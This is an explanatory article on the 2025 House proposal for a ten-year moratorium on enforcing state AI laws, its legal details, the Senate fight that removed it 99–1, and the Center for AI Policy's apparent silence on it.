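# The Center for AI Policy and the 2025 proposal to suspend state AI laws

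## What the moratorium would have done

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that lobbied Congress for laws to reduce catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence. It dates from 2023, according to the nonprofit database Impala. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) is a different organization.

In May 2025, while CAIP was running out of money, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into that year's budget bill. Supporters and opponents both called it the moratorium. The House passed the bill by one vote, but the Senate rewrote the moratorium and then removed it by 99 votes to 1, so it never took effect.

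The moratorium relied on preemption. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also write the displacement into the statute, which lawyers call express preemption. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explains that the moratorium would have used express preemption. Kevin Frazier is a fellow at the University of Texas law school. Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and had argued for a moratorium since 2024.

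### The House text

The moratorium was subsection 43201(c) of H.R. 1, the U.S. Congress's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. It barred states and their political subdivisions from enforcing, for ten years from enactment, any of their own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. The rest of Section 43201 gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI.

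The moratorium would have applied to political subdivisions, such as cities and counties, so a San Francisco or Minneapolis ordinance against rent-setting algorithms would have been subject to the same rules as a state statute. Federal agencies could still have applied federal law.

The moratorium would have barred states only from enforcing AI laws, so a legislature could still have passed one. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, considered this unlikely. The bill did not define "enforce", which left some doubt about whether it covered private lawsuits. Cantwell thought it did, and counted laws that let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue among those the moratorium would block, though one could argue that a citizen's lawsuit under a state AI law is not enforcement by the state. The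 exemptions give her reading some support, because they treat civil liability as one of the burdens a state could not put on AI alone.

The drafters took their definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2020 federal statute. The statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The proposal defined an AI system as any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs even partly on AI. "Automated decision system" was broader still, covering any computation built on AI, machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produces a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, "to materially influence or replace human decision making". A credit-scoring formula built on decades-old statistics would seem to qualify. Frazier and Thierer, who favored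 the moratorium, also called the definitions broad.

The exemptions covered:

- laws whose "primary purpose and effect" is to clear obstacles to AI, or to speed up permits, zoning, procurement and similar procedures for it;
- laws that put no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, liability, tax and so on), unless federal law imposes that requirement or a general law imposes it in the same way on non-AI systems with comparable functions;
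- laws that charge no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, cost-based and the same for comparable non-AI systems;
- any provision, to the extent that breaking it carries a criminal penalty.

The exemption was loosely worded. The word "and" joins its conditions, which cover a law's purpose, requirements and fees, so on a literal reading a law had to meet all of them. An ordinary consumer-protection statute would then get no exemption, because its purpose has nothing to do with speeding up AI. Frazier and Thierer listed the conditions as alternatives. But if meeting any one were enough, the fee condition would exempt every state AI law that charges no fee, leaving little of the ban. The drafters probably meant to exempt laws that promote AI and laws that treat AI no worse than other technology, but a court would have found little in the wording to support that reading.

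### Colorado's AI Act, step by step

Colorado passed a law in 2024 on "high-risk" AI systems, roughly those that help decide things like who gets a job or a loan. According to Cantwell's summary, the law as it stood in June 2025 would have required companies that develop or deploy such systems to use reasonable care from 1 February 2026 to protect consumers from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. A company that followed certain provisions of the law would have been presumed to have taken that care.

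Could Colorado still have enforced it?

1. *Is it a state law that regulates AI systems in interstate commerce?* Yes. AI systems are its whole subject, and companies sell hiring and lending software across state lines.
2. *Is its main purpose to promote AI or streamline procedures for it?* No. Its purpose is to protect consumers.
3. *Does it put a substantive requirement on AI?* Yes, a duty of care. The duty comes from Colorado and not from federal law, and a company that makes the same decisions with non-AI software does not owe it. The allowance for general laws is therefore no help.
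4. *Does it charge a fee?* Cantwell mentions none, but a law that has already failed on purpose and requirements gains nothing from that.
5. *Does a violation carry a criminal penalty?* Cantwell describes a civil duty, with no crime attached.

Cantwell lists Colorado's Act among the laws the moratorium would have blocked. The Act would have stayed on the books, but if the moratorium had become law in July 2025, nobody could have made a company comply with it until July 2035. On the face of the text, Colorado might have kept a provision enforceable by making its violation a crime. The bill could therefore have encouraged criminal penalties, even though it was meant to reduce the burden on AI companies.

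If a lender's chatbot misquoted an interest rate, a state could have argued that the moratorium still let it enforce its general ban on deceptive business practices. Such a ban does not mention AI, and it applies equally to a lender whose ordinary web calculator shows the wrong figure. The state could have argued that the law does not "regulate" AI, or that it falls under the exemption for general laws. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and the moratorium's most active defender in the House, said that under laws of this kind "the states will be free to do that", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

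Opponents were less sure. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, told The Markup (2025) that one could reasonably read the exemptions as saving state privacy law, but that counting on courts to agree was risky when the rest of the ban was so sweeping. Frazier and Thierer pointed to the presumption against preemption, a rule of interpretation by which courts leave state powers alone unless Congress clearly meant to displace them. They conceded that lawyers dispute how far the rule applies when a statute expressly preempts state law.

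The moratorium would have blocked only parts of many state laws. Cantwell counted 17 states whose privacy statutes let consumers opt out of profiling, meaning automated evaluation of things like their health or finances. She expected most of each statute to survive, but not the parts on automated systems. Frazier and Thierer expected much the same split between general privacy rules and AI-specific additions. The moratorium would have allowed prosecutions under deepfake laws but blocked civil remedies. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, examined enacted laws in five areas, including children's online safety and governments' own use of AI.

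### A ban with nothing in its place

Congress preempts state law fairly often, usually by replacing state rules with a federal standard, as with the Food and Drug Administration's rules on drugs and medical devices. But Section 43201 neither set rules for AI developers nor directed any agency to write them.

Frazier and Thierer answered that Congress had done this before. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 stopped states from blocking new telecom providers, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 suspended certain taxes on internet access and online commerce. They wrote that Congress did not substitute a new regime of its own in either case. They also cited the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services, as an example of Congress keeping states out of a national market.

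These precedents are real but narrow. The 1998 act was about taxes. Federal regulators continued to police aircraft safety after 1978, and telecoms had a federal regulator throughout. AI in 2025 had no comparable regulator and no general federal statute. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the proposal "an unprecedented giveaway to industry". "Unprecedented" is too strong if it refers only to preempting state laws without replacing them, but it seems about right for a ban covering almost every use of a whole technology.

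### Why it was in a budget bill

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills, limits debate so that a simple majority is enough. Republicans held 53 seats, so they could have passed a moratorium in the reconciliation bill without the seven or more Democratic votes that a separate bill would have needed.

Reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd rule, which forbids "extraneous" matter. Frazier and Thierer thought the moratorium was most vulnerable under two of the rule's six tests: whether a provision changes federal spending or revenue, and whether any such change is "merely incidental" to some other aim. Any senator can object to a provision under the rule. If the presiding officer upholds the objection on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Keeping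 the provision takes 60 votes.

The ban on state laws shared a section with $500 million for federal computers. Obernolte told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the ban was needed to "safeguard" that money, according to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech. The idea was that conflicting state laws would slow the spread of the commercial AI the government wanted to buy. The argument is weak, since the Commerce Department could have bought AI systems whether or not Colorado regulated them. Even Sen. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who liked the ban, told reporters he was unsure it would get through Senate procedure, according to Fortune (2025).

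### Through the House

The idea dates to May 2024, when Thierer proposed a "learning period" moratorium that would have limited new federal mandates as well as state laws. On 8 May 2025 Sen. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, asked a panel of technology executives whether they would support a ten-year learning period or some other form of preemption. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was not sure what a learning period meant but liked the sound of a single light-touch federal approach. Hendrix (2025) traces this history in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*.

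Three days later, on Sunday 11 May, Rep. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired Energy and Commerce, released the text. The committee met on Tuesday afternoon and approved the moratorium early on Wednesday 14 May. The record of actions in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) shows that members voted separately on each part of their package. The communications part, which contained the moratorium, passed 29–24. Some accounts give 30–24, which was the vote on the health part. An amendment by Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, to remove the moratorium had failed 24–29.

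On 16 May the House Budget Committee voted down the whole reconciliation bill, but Republican leaders revived it within days and revised the moratorium before it reached the floor. The original wording, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025), covered any law "regulating" AI and had no exemption for criminal penalties. The U.S. Congress' *Comparative Print*, a marked-up comparison of the drafts, shows that the revision added this exemption and the phrases about limiting or restricting AI and about interstate commerce. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer-protection groups and mattered for enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material. Another edit, which appears only in the text that passed, limited the ban to a state's own laws, presumably so that state attorneys general could keep enforcing federal ones.

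Rep. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove the moratorium from the bill in the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of floor debate, but failed. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May. Members had argued far more about taxes and spending than about AI, so the vote is a poor measure of their views on the moratorium.

### The case for it, and the reply

Supporters of the moratorium pointed first to the number of AI bills. Frazier and Thierer wrote that lawmakers across the United States had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. A company that sells nationwide could face 50 sets of rules. Frazier and Thierer cited pending bills in New York and Illinois, each of which would have required AI developers to file a different kind of report and undergo regular outside audits. Large companies can absorb such costs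 more easily than small ones, and Obernolte defended the ban as a way to protect small companies rather than favor Big Tech.

The figure of 1,000 overstates the problem because it counts proposals. Covington's lawyers wrote that states enacted "dozens" of AI laws in 2024 and 2025. That is still enough for some conflict, but the patchwork is much smaller. The Center for American Progress noted that in the early internet years, Congress often waited for concrete evidence of conflicts before it stepped in.

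The moratorium was also meant to give Congress time to act. Obernolte said that nobody believed AI should go unregulated and that regulating it was Congress's job. "No one wants this to go on for ten years," he told the committee. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed his state's AI Act, also backed a pause, but of two to four years. Obernolte wanted to stop the states first partly because, he argued, legislatures grow attached to their own laws. He blamed them for blocking a federal privacy law the year before.

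Critics mainly replied that Congress would not use the time. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California Assembly, pointed out that Congress had repeatedly failed to regulate the internet, social media and privacy, and she predicted a "decade-long regulatory vacuum". Some Republicans also wanted Congress to legislate first. Sen. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects artists' voices from AI imitation, said Congress could not call for a moratorium until it had passed a preemptive law.

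The text supports the critics on this point. If the aim was to give Congress time to legislate, the drafters could have made the ban short, or had it lapse unless federal rules arrived by a set date. Instead, the ban would have begun on the day of enactment and run for ten years even if Congress did nothing. Any company content with no rules would have had good reason to oppose federal ones.

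## What CAIP said and did about the moratorium

CAIP appears to have made no public statement about the moratorium. *CAIP work*, its dated list of articles, press releases, letters and events, has no title on the subject. CAIP had usually been quick to comment on federal AI news. It put out press releases when Donald Trump picked David Sacks as his AI adviser in December 2024, when Sen. Mitt Romney and others introduced a bill on catastrophic AI risks later that month, and when the press reported coming layoffs at the federal AI Safety Institute in February 2025. The list has only two entries after 6 May 2025, a report on AI agents (22 May) and one on whistleblowers (19 June).

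A list of titles can miss a passing remark about the moratorium. The most likely place for one was CAIP's newsletter, which covered three developments per issue for people who work on AI policy. Center for AI Policy's *AI Policy Weekly #76*, published around the time of the House vote, covered Trump's AI deals with Gulf states, Google's product announcements and a new whistleblower bill. Its author, Jakub Kraus, did not mention the moratorium, even in the items about CAIP's own work. The previous two issues led with Trump's budget proposal and a Copyright Office report on AI, according to the *AI Policy Weekly* entry in Reletter, a newsletter directory, but either could have mentioned the moratorium further down.

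In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, which announced CAIP's closing, Kraus reviewed what Congress had done about AI since December 2023. The review also omits the moratorium, although the House had passed it by then. This omission means less than the one in issue 76, because Kraus was listing laws that Congress had enacted and bills that CAIP had endorsed, and the moratorium was neither.

A lack of public statements is only weak evidence about what CAIP told congressional staff about the moratorium. On 20 May, two days before the House voted, CAIP held a panel on AI agents in the Rayburn House Office Building. Its staff could have raised the moratorium there or in private. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, counted 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years. He also wrote that three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, and that naming them would be a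 serious breach of Washington norms. After CAIP laid off most of its staff, it kept a small reserve for "confidential review of key federal legislation", according to its donation page.

### What Green-Lowe wrote about state laws

The closest thing to a CAIP position on the moratorium is a passage in Green-Lowe's appeal for donations, the first post in his series *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He wrote that CAIP had 30 days to find money, and it announced its closure around the end of May, so he probably wrote the post in early May, before or just as Guthrie released the moratorium's text.

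Green-Lowe said CAIP lobbied Congress rather than the states because federal officials might block state laws. He thought such laws would probably restrain AI companies somewhat better than voluntary promises. But he saw "a serious risk" that the federal government would overrule state AI safety laws, because it backed the companies as important to national security and the economy. It could do so directly, through preemption, or by pressuring state officials. As an example of pressure, he cited SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. After the legislature passed it in 2024, members of California's congressional delegation pressed Gov. Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it.

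He also thought the states were outmatched. He wrote that Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, while the entire Civil Division of California's Department of Justice had a budget of $20 million. This compares lobbying spending with a legal budget, so it shows little beyond Meta's size.

Green-Lowe had therefore anticipated something like the moratorium. He used the prospect of preemption as a reason to work on Congress, but did not ask anyone to fight preemption itself. He valued an act of Congress more than a state law because Congress rarely repeals its own laws.

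Green-Lowe wrote in his appeal that CAIP did "not currently advocate for a moratorium". He was referring to a halt to advanced AI research, not the ban on state laws.

CAIP's record on SB 1047 is better evidence of how it regarded state regulation. In September 2024 it urged Newsom to sign the bill, and on the 30th it condemned his veto. Two weeks later it published a letter to the *Financial Times*, which it summarized as "States cannot afford to wait any longer to begin setting AI safety rules." SB 1047 would have put civil duties on AI developers, and the House text of the moratorium would have stopped California from enforcing duties of that kind. CAIP would therefore be expected to oppose the moratorium in 2025 unless it had changed its mind about state regulation, though this is an inference from its position on an earlier bill.

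### What CAIP wanted from Congress

On 29 April 2025, twelve days before Guthrie released the moratorium's text, CAIP announced the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, a complete draft bill that it offered to lawmakers as a model. CAIP had published a first version in April 2024. Green-Lowe described the new version as "more Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on government administration.

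The bill targeted the most advanced general-purpose AI systems and the chips and data centers behind them. Its central provision would have required companies to let private auditors examine new frontier models for catastrophic risks. A small new federal office would then have checked whether each audit was accurate and complete, and could have blocked the model's release if it was not satisfied. The office would also have had special powers to recruit technical staff who understood the models well enough to judge the audits.

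Some companies already hired outside evaluators, but Green-Lowe argued that they had little bargaining power because no law required companies to use them. They often got a preview version of the model and too little time. If a company could not release its model without an adequate audit, it would have a reason to give evaluators proper access.

The rest of the bill covered:

- **Hardware.** The largest data centers would have had to meet minimum cybersecurity standards and check who their customers were. Wholesalers would have had to report if they sold 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter.
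- **Liability.** If a model's developer, the maker of a plug-in and a user together caused a catastrophe, each could have been liable for all of the damage. A developer could not have escaped by passing the risky work to a partner with no money. The federal government could have sued over major security risks, and groups of victims could have sued over losses of at least $1 billion.
- **Emergencies.** The government could have acted at once against an AI system that was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control.

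A separate analysis office would have followed trends in AI hardware and software and advised the rest of the government.

Green-Lowe did not expect Congress to pass the bill soon. He wanted it ready for when a disaster or slowly growing public support made Congress willing to act. He argued that Congress had been alarmed about AI in 2023, but that the AI safety movement had no concrete bill to offer.

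In January CAIP proposed a smaller Action Plan for 2025. The plan called for whistleblower protection, better cybersecurity and safety planning by the developers of frontier models. CAIP also submitted fifteen proposals for the annual defense and spending bills, which Green-Lowe called essentially the only two bills that Congress must pass every year. The moratorium was in a separate bill, the reconciliation bill.

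CAIP made the most visible progress on whistleblower protections. In May, Sen. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chaired the Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would have barred employers from punishing workers who reported security failures, violations of federal law or neglected dangers to the public. Workers could have complained to the Department of Labor and, if it did not decide within 180 days, taken the case to a jury. Those who won could have gotten their jobs back and received double their lost wages. CAIP endorsed the bill in Grassley's press release.

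Blackburn was one of the bill's Senate sponsors, and Obernolte, who was defending the moratorium at the time, was one of the two House members behind the companion bill. This gave CAIP a practical reason to avoid a public quarrel with him over state laws, although nothing in its published work suggests that this is why it stayed quiet.

### Strong federal rules and state laws

CAIP could consistently call for federal regulation of AI and oppose a ban on state regulation, because the moratorium came with no federal rules. CAIP's complaint was that Congress had passed no binding safety rules for AI developers.

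CAIP could have objected to the moratorium whether or not its own bill would have preempted state law. Green-Lowe's description of the bill mentions no preemption clause, but he was summarizing it for donors and might have left one out. If the bill let states add their own requirements, the moratorium would have taken away something CAIP's plan allowed. If the bill displaced state safety laws, it would have replaced them with mandatory audits and a federal office that could block a dangerous model, whereas the moratorium would have suspended state laws without putting anything in their place.

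State laws also helped anyone seeking a federal law, because a company facing different rules in California, New York and Illinois has a reason to accept a single national standard, even a fairly strict one. A ten-year ban on state laws would have removed most of that reason. Green-Lowe did not make this argument, but it follows from his view that companies respond to incentives and rarely restrain themselves.

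A CAIP supporter could still have cared little about the moratorium. If the federal government was likely to overrule state safety laws anyway, as Green-Lowe feared, then defending them was a poor use of a staff of ten or fewer. The moratorium also would not have stopped Congress from passing the audit bill or the whistleblower bill. And most of the laws at stake were outside CAIP's field. For example, CAIP's bill focused on catastrophic risks and would not have replaced Colorado's AI Act.

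That is a better reason for treating the issue as a low priority than for supporting the moratorium. The moratorium would have blocked state safety laws for the most powerful models along with other state AI laws, and Green-Lowe thought such safety laws had at least some value.

### The coalition letters

Opponents of the moratorium sent Congress several public letters signed by many organizations. CAIP did not sign those dated 19 May, 25 June, 27 June or 30 June 2025.

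The National Consumer Law Center posted the May letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which went to Speaker Mike Johnson, Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries and the other members of Congress. The signers wrote five days after the Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium, and called its scope "sweeping". They described themselves as organizations committed to civil rights, consumer protection and responsible innovation. CAIP might have agreed with the whole letter, but it focused on catastrophic risk, and the organizers may never have asked it to join.

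CAIP was still running when that letter went out in May, but it had stopped most of its work by the time of the June letters, which responded to the Senate's revisions. A missing signature in late June is therefore almost no evidence of its views. Even a missing signature in May might not reflect its views on the moratorium, because a group may disagree with a paragraph, hear about the letter too late or have other things to do.

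CAIP did take part in joint letters at other times. In November 2024 it published one in which twelve organizations urged Congress to pass bipartisan AI legislation before the end of the year. This was probably the open letter that Green-Lowe wrote CAIP had organized for moderate bills, such as those funding federal work on voluntary AI standards. He also wrote that CAIP and groups in other fields, from AI ethics to the music industry, sometimes signed each other's letters.

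He explained that such support mattered because most congressional offices back a bill only if they think it can pass, so their staff often asked CAIP what other groups thought of its proposals. He was frustrated that CAIP had been the only listed endorser of a 2024 bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA, because he thought Congress would read other groups' silence as a sign that the risk was unimportant. By the same reasoning, CAIP's silence on the moratorium hurt the opposition, though probably only a little, since the moratorium had plenty of other public opponents.

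CAIDP, the group with the similar name, did sign the letter of 30 June. Its leaders had also attacked the ban on 21 May in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, where *Proposed Moratorium on US State AI Laws is Short-Sighted and Ill-Conceived* (Rotenberg, Hickok and Randolph, 2025) argued that states had set up critical safeguards while Congress failed to pass meaningful AI legislation. CAIP's Joe Kwon published an article in the same magazine at about that time, but it was about AI transparency.

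## How the Senate came to remove the moratorium

The House's flat ban would probably have broken the Byrd rule. Cruz, whose Senate committee handled this part of the bill, spent June turning the ban into a condition on federal money.

### Tying the ban to broadband

The text that Cruz released on 5 June tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet service to places that lack it. The bill would have added $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure. A state that wanted BEAD funding would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years. Inside Global Tech explained that this link to federal spending made a favorable ruling under the Byrd rule more likely.

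Roll Call (2025) reported that the new text dropped the House's ban. But according to *The moratorium fight continues*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, Sen. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, noticed that the original wording was still there next to the broadband condition and asked whether this was a drafting error. Alvarez (2025) also reads the text this way in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the Center for American Progress. Under this reading, a state that refused the money would still have lost the power to enforce its AI laws. Cruz had also left out the House's exemption for criminal penalties. Without it, according to Alvarez, prosecutors might no longer have been able to use laws such as Utah's, which extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

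Gabriel Weil, a law professor who followed the proposal closely, told Transformer that the new $500 million was "a fig leaf" and that the Senate parliamentarian would probably reject the provision. *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, reported that Vice President JD Vance and Sen. John Cornyn of Texas also expected a rejection. But the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared the provision on Saturday 21 June. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who was lobbying against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told Obsolete he had never seen such a ruling in his career.

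### How much money a state would risk

On 25 June, Cruz published an updated text that renamed the ban a "temporary pause" and, according to the Center for American Progress, tied it more closely to BEAD. In the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, he called the $500 million program optional and promised that it would not affect "tech-neutral" state laws, such as consumer protection laws.

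Opponents doubted that the moratorium was optional for states. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) had pointed out that the June 5 text would have let the Commerce Department take back BEAD grants from states that did not comply. The department had already committed that money to the states. Cruz maintained that only the new $500 million was at stake. Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), concluded in a June 26 memo that a court would most likely apply the updated text to all $42.45 billion in BEAD funding.

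MacDonough reopened her review that week. On Friday 27 June she cleared the provision again, but only if its conditions applied to the new $500 million alone, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz said, "The issue is settled."

Under the narrowed version, only states that accepted any of the new money had to suspend their AI laws. If one of those states enforced its laws anyway, the Commerce Department could withdraw "grant funds awarded to" the state. Obsolete read this as covering the state's older BEAD grant as well as the new money.

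A typical state would have risked a large grant to get a small one. The bill reserved $25 million of the $500 million for negotiating bulk discounts, so an even split of the rest among the fifty states would have given each $9.5 million. An even split of the original BEAD fund comes to about $850 million per state. The actual shares would have varied considerably.

This also changed which states the moratorium was likely to bind. California could have turned down the new money and kept all its AI laws. Obsolete argued that Republican states, which tend to have smaller budgets and more rural residents, would be more tempted to take it. Montana and New York were due to receive similar amounts from BEAD, but Montana's share equaled 22 percent of its state budget and New York's equaled 0.3 percent. Supporters of the moratorium had complained mostly about laws in Democratic states, and by late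 June those states could have avoided it most easily.

### The five-year deal

The amendment to remove the moratorium would pass with four Republican votes if every Democrat supported it. Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky had reportedly signed a letter asking the majority leader, John Thune, to remove the moratorium. Two more Republicans, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott, had voiced concerns.

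On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise. It cut the pause to five years and named several kinds of state law that could survive it, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites Politico's reporting that Blackburn agreed partly because she thought it would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

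The full text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), listed the protected laws as examples of "generally applicable" law. Such laws could address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems and to "reasonably effectuate" their broader purposes. Earlier drafts had exempted general laws without these conditions.

Blackburn particularly wanted to save the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's law against AI imitation of artists' voices. Suppose Tennessee had taken the new BEAD money and then tried to enforce the Act against a company whose app clones a country singer's voice. The company would have argued that the state had agreed to pause its AI laws. Tennessee would have replied that the list of exceptions mentions a person's voice. The company would have answered that even a listed law must not burden AI disproportionately, and that the ELVIS Act burdens hardly anyone except AI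 companies.

Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary published that same Sunday night, that the company would probably have won. The Act almost exclusively targets AI systems and their outputs, they wrote, so AI companies would bear nearly all of its cost. Tennessee might have replied that the burden test applied only to the last item on the list, "a body of common law" (law that judges develop through their decisions). Arnold and Bullock thought this reading unlikely, because a comma separates the test from the list, which suggests that it covers every item, and because common law is so general that it would rarely single out AI.

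Supporters of the deal thought the clause mattered much less. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the new wording only named some laws that the exemption for general laws would cover. A court could also have found a burden on voice-cloning companies proportionate if the law's purpose was to stop voice cloning. But the amendment did not define "disproportionate", and Arnold and Bullock expected that companies could sue to block enforcement. Tennessee might have spent years in court defending a law that Blackburn believed she had saved, even if the state eventually won.

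The compromise halved the length of the pause, but it might have let states enforce fewer of their laws during that time than the earlier version would have. In a statement circulated by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, the AFL-CIO, the largest U.S. labor federation, objected that the burden test would apply even to long-standing common law on matters like fraud and negligence. Arnold and Bullock had a similar worry about general data-protection and facial-recognition laws.

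### Monday night and the vote

The deal lasted less than a day. On Monday 30 June, advocacy groups sent LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders, and the conservative activist Mike Davis and the podcaster Steve Bannon reportedly called Blackburn's office, according to Transformer. A coalition of more than 130 organizations opposed the new text, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Cantwell and Markey filed an amendment to remove the whole provision.

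That night Blackburn gave up the compromise and joined Cantwell. She said the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" and repeated that Congress should legislate first.

Cruz took the floor just after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July. He said Trump had called the deal "terrific", and he blamed its failure on "outside interests", including China, Newsom and the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten. PBS noted that he did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had opposed the moratorium. Then he withdrew the compromise. He said many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", so he suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of who supported it.

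Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. She told the Senate that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy or AI imitation and that the states had acted instead.

Her amendment, number 2814, read in full, "Strike section 40012." She offered it for herself and Cantwell, and a separate entry in the Congressional Record (2025) adds Amy Klobuchar, Lisa Murkowski and Andy Kim as cosponsors. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) also lists Markey and Susan Collins among the senators who submitted it. The Senate adopted it 99–1 in roll call vote 363. According to the Senate Press Gallery (2025) floor log, the result came at 4:24 a.m., and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only no vote. The Senate passed the whole bill around noon, 51–50, with Tillis again voting no and Vance breaking the tie.

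### What 99–1 measures

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Tillis voting no, but the margin is a poor measure of how many senators opposed preemption. Cruz voted for removal, as did Moreno, who had said he liked the ban. Once Cruz had withdrawn the compromise and endorsed the amendment, senators had nothing to gain by voting to keep the moratorium, and would have had to defend that vote to a governor or attorney general back home.

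Only a handful of the 53 Republican senators had objected by name before the deal collapsed, and that number is a better guide to Republican opposition than the vote. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, also warned against reading the vote as near-unanimous opposition to a ban on state AI laws. She attributed the defeat to the way Cruz had drafted the proposal to get it through reconciliation.

It is also unclear whether the compromise would have passed if Blackburn had stood by it. Cruz said it would have passed easily. But if Hawley, Paul, Collins and Murkowski had all joined the Democrats, opponents would have had 51 votes without her. Nobody knows how Collins and Murkowski would have voted on the five-year version. According to Obsolete, opponents also feared that Thune could restore the moratorium in a final package of amendments, which would have been easier after a close vote than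 after a 99–1 vote.

### Why the moratorium lost

State officials had objected well before the deal. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and 260 state legislators (half of them Republicans) opposed the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from Cantwell. On 18 June Blackburn had appeared with Cantwell and the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee to discuss the harm the ban might do. This opposition helps explain why Cruz needed a compromise, but not why Blackburn accepted one on Sunday and abandoned it on Monday, since she had known about most of the opposition when she made the deal.

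By Monday night, LawAI had published its reading of the burden clause, and conservative activists were pressing Senator Marsha Blackburn to back out of the compromise. AP's *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban* gives most of the credit to conservatives. Davis went on Bannon's show to urge viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for Big Tech. He also said he had texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The only evidence for the texts is Davis's own account. But the White House did not insist on the moratorium, and after the vote it said Trump fully supported the bill the Senate had passed.

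Child-safety and artists' groups influenced the outcome through Blackburn, who had made her support conditional on addressing their concerns. Parents whose children had died also appealed to lawmakers to remove the provision, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Blackburn accepted the deal when she thought it protected children and performers, and withdrew when it seemed not to. The drafting of the burden clause was therefore the most likely immediate cause of the collapse, though the calls from Davis and Bannon may have hastened her decision.

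AI safety groups helped bring the drafting problem to Blackburn's attention. According to Transformer, she might not have changed her mind without the organizing and campaigning of Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI. Its author nevertheless called the result a win for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety, and guessed that a moratorium covering only laws like SB 1047 would have passed. That guess can't be tested, but it fits Blackburn's stated objections, which were about children, performers and privacy. The LawAI analysis that probably helped change her mind was also about the ELVIS Act and child-abuse laws rather than catastrophic risk.

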